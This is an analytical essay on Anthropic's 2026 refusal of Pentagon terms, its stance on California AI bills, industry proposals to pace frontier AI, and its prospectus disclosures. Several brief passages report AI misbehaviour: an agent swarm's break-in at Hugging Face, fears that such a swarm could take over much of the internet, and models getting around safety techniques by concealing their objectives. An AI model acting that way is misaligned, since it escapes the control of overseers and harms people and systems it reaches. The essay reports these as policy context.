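American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these limits were in force and had not treated them as a danger.

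That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put similar wording into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

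Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

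More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Within days, after criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance. OpenAI claimed limits much like Anthropic's, but relied more on existing law and its own technical safeguards to uphold them. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department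 of War* (Amodei, 2026).

### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order and the ban on dealings with contractors. She ruled against all three on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the 2010 law used for the first designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

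Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the second designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018. The court declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority read the law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny the Pentagon its use, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk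 the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the second designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other federal business and unrelated work by its contractor customers.

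### What Anthropic stood to lose

| Threat before the refusal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removal from the Pentagon's systems | In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude |
| A ban on working with the Pentagon's partners | Hegseth announced one. Judge Lin blocked it after four weeks, but contractors still can't use Claude in Pentagon systems |
| A ban on working with other agencies | Trump ordered one. Judge Lin blocked it after four weeks |
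| Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act | The government did not use the act |

The contract was small. Its ceiling was $200 million, an average of at most $100 million a year, which was less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of $14 billion in February. Agencies outside the Pentagon were paying little, since Anthropic had offered them Claude for $1 under an August 2025 agreement.

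The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Like Apple's lawyers in 2015, Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate the harm, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

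Some of the harm was immediate. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The March injunction blocked the broadest measures. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos.

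The Pentagon did take its own business elsewhere, though accounts differ on when. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the transfer of classified work to other suppliers was nearly complete.

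Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude only for payroll would be within its rights, but it might find dropping Claude easier than proving to the Pentagon that its payroll work is separate from its Pentagon work.

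Anthropic's October prospectus warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also mentions political risks, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment of staff in visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In a prospectus, companies list whatever might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that the losses occurred. But officials' hostility may have contributed to the June order against Fable and Mythos. Anthropic also has legal fees, which are undisclosed but perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

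The cost Anthropic expected on 26 February matters most for judging its motive. Suppose it was certain to lose $100 million from the Pentagon and would lose another $3 billion if the wider ban took hold. Its expected cost was $400 million if it gave the wider ban a 10% chance, and $1.6 billion if it gave it a 50% chance.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic leaned towards the lower figure. On 27 February, its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* told customers that Hegseth had no legal authority to restrict their other work. But the company was trying to reassure them, and even an unlawful ban can frighten customers until a court blocks it.

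### Downloads, allies and revenue

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Anthropic had released no new model that day, so the dispute was probably the main cause. Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but that period includes nearly two months before the order. Claude had already reached the top ten in early February, after a Super Bowl ad mocked chatbots that show ads.

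Anthropic also gained allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. Support from competitors' staff suggests that the refusal could help with hiring. Many of the other supporters were defending principles they cared about regardless of their opinion of Anthropic, such as free speech or limits on government power over contractors.

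Anthropic's revenue rose quickly after the refusal. Its annual run rate passed $30 billion in the spring, according to DIGITIMES. By the beginning of June it was $47 billion, and investors had just valued the company at about $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The timing alone doesn't show that the refusal caused this growth.

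Most of that growth probably had other causes. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year before the dispute. At that pace, $14 billion in mid-February would have become about $28 billion by the beginning of June. The remaining $19 billion includes any effect of the dispute, but also the effects of other changes. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and it announced Mythos in April. DIGITIMES attributes the growth to rapid adoption of the models, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s $65B Raise* links the valuation to demand from businesses.

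Sacra, a research firm, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. People who downloaded Claude in protest are mostly smaller customers. If smaller customers also accounted for 26% of the unexplained $19 billion, their share was about $5 billion. If a fifth of that came from people who admired the refusal, the refusal brought in about $1 billion a year in revenue.

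That fifth is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero. The dispute could also have raised or lowered spending by large customers, since some may have trusted Anthropic more for standing firm, while others may have avoided a supplier that was fighting the government. Not all new users were profitable, either. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, so free users of Claude competed with paying customers for its chips.

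The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic's higher valuation was a sign that it didn't need an injunction. Judge Lin answered that the first injunction had restored the earlier state of affairs, and that nothing showed Anthropic would escape harm without it. When investors valued the company in May 2026, a court had already protected it from the worst of the penalty.

Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, instead reads the dispute as a sign that safety constrains Anthropic rather than giving it a lasting advantage, because it limits whom the company can serve. Anthropic's growth doesn't refute this, since the company might have grown faster if it had signed. OpenAI, which did sign, is a poor comparison because the dispute affected it too, with some users leaving ChatGPT for Claude in protest.

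### Principle, publicity or control

On the most favourable reading, Anthropic held to a principle and expected to lose by doing so. The best evidence is that it took the same position in private. Amodei defended the two limits in emails to the Pentagon from December 2025, before the press covered the dispute, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits predated those emails. When Anthropic refused, it knew about the threats and could see that competitors were ready to replace it, but it could not know that Claude would top the app charts or that a judge would block the wider ban within a month.

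Government officials interpreted the refusal as a calculated investment in Anthropic's brand. Hegseth called it "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations. Anthropic did have a reputation to protect, and backing down would have damaged it with customers and staff, so refusing benefited the company even if it won no new admirers. The Super Bowl advertisement had also shown that Anthropic could attract users by contrasting itself with OpenAI. In the leaked memo, Amodei noted that Claude had risen to second place in the App Store.

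Amodei wrote that memo after the refusal, so it shows that he noticed the return, not that he planned for it. Anyone who holds the brand theory also has to explain why Anthropic would take such a large risk for an uncertain gain. If Judge Lin was right that the government was punishing public criticism, the publicity that attracted users also made the penalty worse. A company interested only in profit might have accepted terms like OpenAI's, which allowed it to claim similar limits and keep the business. It might instead have hoped to attract attention and then settle, and on 4 March Michael did write that the two sides were "very close". But by then the government had announced the ban, and a company that refused as an investment would have had to be unusually confident that the ban would be lifted.

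Both sides also described the dispute as one about control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael cited a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic told the Pentagon to call it in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. An officer could reasonably object to asking a software company for permission mid-operation. But Judge Lin found that the limits existed only on paper, because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't alter or switch off a model once it had delivered it. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned about future versions, which the Pentagon would eventually need and whose behaviour Anthropic would shape through training.

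Control over how customers used its models was certainly at stake, but Anthropic could have wanted that control either to prevent misuse or to have power for its own sake. Its narrow demands are some evidence against the second motive. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions during the talks, and a company seeking power would have had little reason to defend only these two.

The refusal's narrowness also limits what it can show about Anthropic's principles. Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted 98 or 99% of the uses the military wanted, including planning operations and gathering intelligence on foreigners, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. When media reports said that Anthropic had questioned Claude's role in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company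 had no objection. Google made a broader retreat in 2018, though it gave up a much smaller contract. After thousands of employees protested, it let lapse its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

It is also unclear whether the principle was AI safety. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered the models too unreliable, which is a safety concern in the ordinary sense. Its objection to surveillance was about civil liberties and would apply even if Claude worked perfectly. The refusal may also have prevented little of either harm, because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Its effect depended on whether those suppliers' limits held and whether Anthropic's example made similar limits easier to defend.

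The refusal's ledger has an unusually wide gap between what Anthropic could expect and what it received:

- **Gross cost:** a contract worth up to $200 million, most other Pentagon-related business, legal fees and worse relations with the government. Anthropic also risked losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, most of which the courts seem to have spared it.
- **Private returns:** brand, a surge of new users, and goodwill among researchers whom it might want to hire. Later revenue attributable to the dispute could be anywhere from almost nothing to several billion dollars a year.
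- **What was foreseeable:** the loss of the Pentagon's business, a serious chance of wider punishment, and some public admiration. The expected return was very uncertain. Anthropic could foresee that giving in would hurt its reputation, but had little basis for predicting how many customers a refusal would win.
- **What a purely profit-seeking company would have done:** probably accepted the terms with some face-saving language, as OpenAI's agreement suggests was possible. A company that depended on a reputation for caution might have refused anyway. The refusal is moderate to fairly strong evidence that Anthropic valued something besides profit, but weaker evidence that this was AI safety, since civil liberties or a wish to control its technology could also explain it.

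## Support for AI regulation and for an agreed slowdown

Anthropic was asking legislatures to regulate it while it was resisting the Pentagon. By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing limits on the speed of the whole industry. A law binds competitors as well as the company that asks for it, so it can raise rivals' costs much as Apple's tracking prompt did.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

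Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest companies, turns regulation to its own benefit. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, illustrates this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who did.

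An observer of a Sunday closing law could distinguish its sincere supporters from those who supported it for profit, but an AI company that sincerely fears its own technology and would also profit from burdening its competitors belongs to both groups.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a law can favour large companies without mentioning them. It applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a small company can be fined a much larger share of its revenue. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors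 from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share.

Both changes had faded from the overall figures by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers. Google and Facebook had also lobbied against much of the law, so a company can benefit from a rule it did not want. A rule's requirements for small companies, and large companies' requests while legislators were writing it, are better evidence of motive than who gained.

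### Two California bills

Anthropic took a position on two California bills about catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Both bills measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | SB 1047 (final version, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantially retraining one | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
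| Main duties | A safety plan, the ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 |

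Nobody knew exactly what compliance would cost, but suppose the staff, audits and paperwork came to $5 million a year. Under SB 1047, that would have added at most 5% to the cost of any new model the bill covered. Under SB 53, it would be at most 1% of revenue for any company with full duties. A start-up with a small model would have no compliance costs under either bill.

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It objected to a proposed state agency and to penalties for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the agency and restricted such penalties. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported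 it.

Anthropic asked for amendments that made the bill cheaper for Anthropic but also weaker as a precaution. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would probably not have asked for a lighter law, unless it feared the burden more than they did. Anthropic may have feared it more, because it was then far smaller than Google and Meta, and any fixed cost would have been harder for it to bear. But a company that mainly feared a catastrophe might have wanted the state to step in before one happened.

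Meta had the most reason to feel singled out by SB 1047. It published its models' weights, so it could not withdraw them or block a dangerous user, and the bill might have made it responsible for what others did with them. If the bill would have raised costs for any rival, that rival was probably Meta.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and not smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. This objection was roughly the opposite of the complaint that the bill would crush small companies.

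SB 53 required less, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks and reports on new models, so complying took little new work. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back on this work. That is a reasonable public argument, but a company with a reputation for caution also gains when the law stops its competitors from saving money by being less careful.

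OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. This would have spared developers some duplicate paperwork and left California with less to enforce.

The compute threshold turned out to have a large gap. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had each used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, some far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so some may still fall under it, and Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway. Still, a company that wanted to restrict its rivals would have wanted a threshold they couldn't avoid. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the threshold might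 miss powerful models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a uniform federal standard.

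The reply answers the accusation about start-ups fairly well. It doesn't rule out an advantage over competitors of Anthropic's own size, but in 2025 most of the companies subject to all of SB 53's requirements were larger than Anthropic. Sacks could fairly say that a leading developer's warnings encourage legislators to regulate. But state legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills that year, and most of them dealt with matters such as deepfakes or hiring software, which had little to do with Anthropic's campaign.

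In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about 12 hours of its revenue at the time, to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. A rival political fund, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million to oppose strict state regulation. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Anthropic already knew from Sacks's attack that the White House disliked its lobbying, so it can't have expected the donation to please the administration. It might have hoped for favour from a later Congress. Public First Action also supported chip export controls, which help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers. The sum was trivial for Anthropic, and the political risk was the larger sacrifice.

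Some of that risk materialised. In September 2026 Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash", and that influential politicians had already criticised them. According to Stanciuc, the company also said it expected to keep backing political groups.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic's views on regulation have harmed it, because the fight with the Pentagon began soon after the donation, and the two courts disagreed about whether the government was retaliating for those views. The prospectus also lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission was investigating OpenAI too. At the least, Anthropic's lobbying antagonised the people best placed to write federal rules in its favour. If the lobbying was an attempt at regulatory capture, as it may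 have been, it has worked poorly so far.

### The autumn proposals

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond disclosure and argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

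Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would require agreement among developers in democratic countries, and the third would require an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

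Limiting AI requires a way to measure what is being limited. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

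Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should say the same (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

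Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only the early stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning.

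Kaplan's objection is sound, but objections of this kind can prolong negotiations for years. These exchanges had produced no binding limit by early December.

### Why a conditional offer costs little

Most of these proposals are offers to slow down if the others do. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer $1 billion if everyone did it, and $6 billion if it acted alone and lost customers to faster rivals. Suppose also that the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the others will accept an offer to slow down together.

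For a company that cares only about profit, the expected cost of making the offer is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. If the offer brings goodwill worth at least that much from customers, staff and officials, the company will make it.

Suppose another company would pay $5 billion for the safety that a general slowdown brings, but only $2 billion for the safety it gets by slowing down alone, since its rivals would carry on. Slowing down alone would leave it $4 billion worse off, before counting any goodwill. The conditional offer has an expected benefit of 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million. This company also makes the offer but declines to slow down alone, even though it cares a great deal about safety.

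Both companies behave identically, so the offer is almost no evidence of which one is making it. It would be stronger evidence if acceptance were likely. At a 90% chance of acceptance, the expected cost to the profit-seeking company rises to $900 million, and goodwill worth a few hundred million would no longer justify the offer. In the autumn of 2026, acceptance did not look likely. Leaders of rival companies had agreed to a principle, but an enforceable agreement needed governments, and Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moves far more slowly than AI.

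Anthropic was fairly open that its support depended on what other developers did. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would expect its figures to change if there were coordination on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would do the rest only if the industry did. On this reading, Anthropic also made recursive self-improvement central to its business plan and warned that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

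OpenAI's pledge never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean losing human control sacrifices even less for now. It constrains OpenAI only if somebody can establish that building a given model would have that result, and Altman and Brockman can dispute that when the time comes. Brockman's political donations would be a better guide to OpenAI's commitment. If he began to fund candidates who wanted to make such limits law, he would be spending money against his company's short-term interest.

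### Who gains from an agreed slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was in the lead. Trent wrote that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but serves to keep competitors out. Whether a slowdown would protect the leading company depends on the kind of limit.

A speed limit on AI development protects the leading developer better than a ceiling on capability does. If one developer is three months ahead of another, a law that makes both wait 90 days between generations delays them equally, and the leader keeps its three months. With a ceiling, the leader has to stop first, and the follower catches up unless the leader has met the safety conditions by then.

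An agreed slowdown could even be profitable for every developer that signs it, because each model would have longer to earn back its training cost. Suppose each generation of a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $2 billion a month until the next one replaces it. A developer that releases a new generation every six months profits by $2 billion on each, or $4 billion a year. If it releases one every nine months, it profits by $8 billion on each, or nearly $11 billion a year, as long as customers keep paying for the older model. This potential profit is one reason agreements between rivals to innovate less are suspect under competition law, and why Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support.

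Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Those terms would appeal to any developer, which makes the proposal more likely to succeed but makes his support for it weaker evidence of his motives.

Anthropic's lead was also less secure than Karpf suggested. In October Mowshowitz described a rough patch in how well its models worked in practice compared with OpenAI's, and a quarter of slower revenue growth. A company that was falling behind would have a different selfish reason to ask for a slowdown, since it could use the time to catch up. Because both a leader and a laggard could benefit, critics can always find a selfish explanation for the proposal, so finding one is little evidence that the company's motive is selfish.

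A sincere company has decent reasons to offer nothing stronger. If it stops alone, its customers move to developers that may be less careful, and someone else releases the dangerous models a little later. It may also lose its influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer can pull others towards better practices more strongly when it leads. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races to stay in front also makes everyone else race. Another weakness is that the argument would justify almost any commercial decision.

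### What the companies did without waiting

Amodei's second essay, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's, included steps that did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model from November until at least January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

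These steps cost Anthropic revenue. Third-quarter sales were $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would lose roughly $780 million. But Anthropic gets some of the benefit, because part of the work was to stop thieves from copying its models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

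Anthropic also kept a model for itself that 机器之心 reports was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, then its best public model. That model, from November, was one of three unreleased internal models in Kaplan's figures. A pause in releases reduces sales but need not stop a developer from using its best model in its own research after 14 days.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents or better relations with regulators. They may also have been reacting to a rumour that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei could not have counted on the rise, since shareholders might just as easily have sold on news of a delay. He was, however, under pressure to act, because safety researchers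 had been leaving or criticising the company and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The embedded evaluators had a more mixed start. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Withholding this information protects the public from a faster race and Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose mattered more to Anthropic. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, which a company interested only in publicity might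 not have allowed.

Amodei's requests of legislators may be the best evidence in this group. His framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but it is much more demanding than SB 53. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, which would be expensive for a newcomer close to the frontier. In exchange for such a law, an established company seeking protection would normally ask for an end to stricter state rules and for immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. Amodei opposed both. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he wrote that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. These positions require no sacrifice until a bill passes, but they would make the resulting law less protective of Anthropic.

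| Ledger | Backing SB 1047 and SB 53 | $20 million donation | Offers to slow down together | Anthropic's steps of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | Small compliance costs and some hostility in Washington | About 12 hours of revenue, and more hostility | Almost nothing unless others accept | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars in delayed sales, and staff time |
| Private returns | Brand, regulatory position, protection from less careful competitors; possibly harm to Meta | Influence over future rules, support for chip controls | Brand; if accepted, longer-lived models and possibly a protected lead | Better security, calmer staff and critics, brand |
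| What was foreseeable | That start-ups would bear little of the cost and Anthropic could easily comply | White House anger; an uncertain gain from a later Congress | That no binding agreement was likely soon | The delay and the internal benefits, but not the rise in the share price |
| What a purely profit-seeking company would have done | Probably stayed neutral or opposed them, as most rivals did. Weak evidence of motive | Possibly stayed out or paid the other side. Weak to moderate evidence | The same. Very weak evidence | Possibly a shorter delay for security alone. Weak to moderate evidence, stronger if the steps last |

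## Safety as a selling point to business customers

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so these customers' opinion of its safety work affects its income more directly than a legislator's opinion does. If they prefer a cautious supplier, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to be cautious. In October 2026, Anthropic had to describe this side of its business to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

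### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses. In the same document, it warned that its precautions could slow the improvement of its models relative to competitors' and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

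These statements deserve more weight than advertising because investors can sue over them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can claim damages for an important false statement or omission, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Advertisers have more freedom, since courts tend to treat vague praise as ordinary sales talk. In an undated information sheet for business customers, Anthropic wrote that independent research suggested its models were "more trustworthy than other leading frontier models". Nolan reports that in the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well aligned they were. The difference in tone is striking, although the sheet probably describes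 older models.

The threat of lawsuits matters more because the regulator doesn't certify that a prospectus is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

The same threat makes companies overstate dangers. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening, and failing to mention it would add $500 million to the cost of the resulting lawsuits. Leaving it out has an expected cost of $5 million, while a warning paragraph takes a lawyer a few hours to write. Lawyers therefore list remote dangers alongside likely ones, usually without saying how likely each one is. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The risks it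 lists range from political backlash to an AI catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

The warning that precautions could slow Anthropic down is of this kind, and it gives little idea of how large the cost would be. The statement about attracting customers is also hedged, but it is evidence of what Anthropic foresaw. From October 2026, at least, the company can't describe business customers' trust as an unexpected benefit of its caution. The prospectus is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic expected in 2022, when it held back the first Claude.

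Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Warnings about Mythos may have advertised the model, but they also gave future plaintiffs useful evidence, because a company that has said its model could help hackers will find it hard to argue in court that it never expected an attack.

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. That omission matters to the public, but the focus on Anthropic's own costs makes the document well suited to estimating *B*, the private return, and *C*, the gross cost. It is a poor guide to *v*, the value Anthropic places on safety itself. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal business. Anthropic is likely to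 emphasize different things to different audiences, since investors would rather hear that safety is profitable and safety researchers would rather hear that the company will accept losses.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. A false claim about a past delay would be easier to disprove than a false warning about the future, because the company's own records would contradict it.

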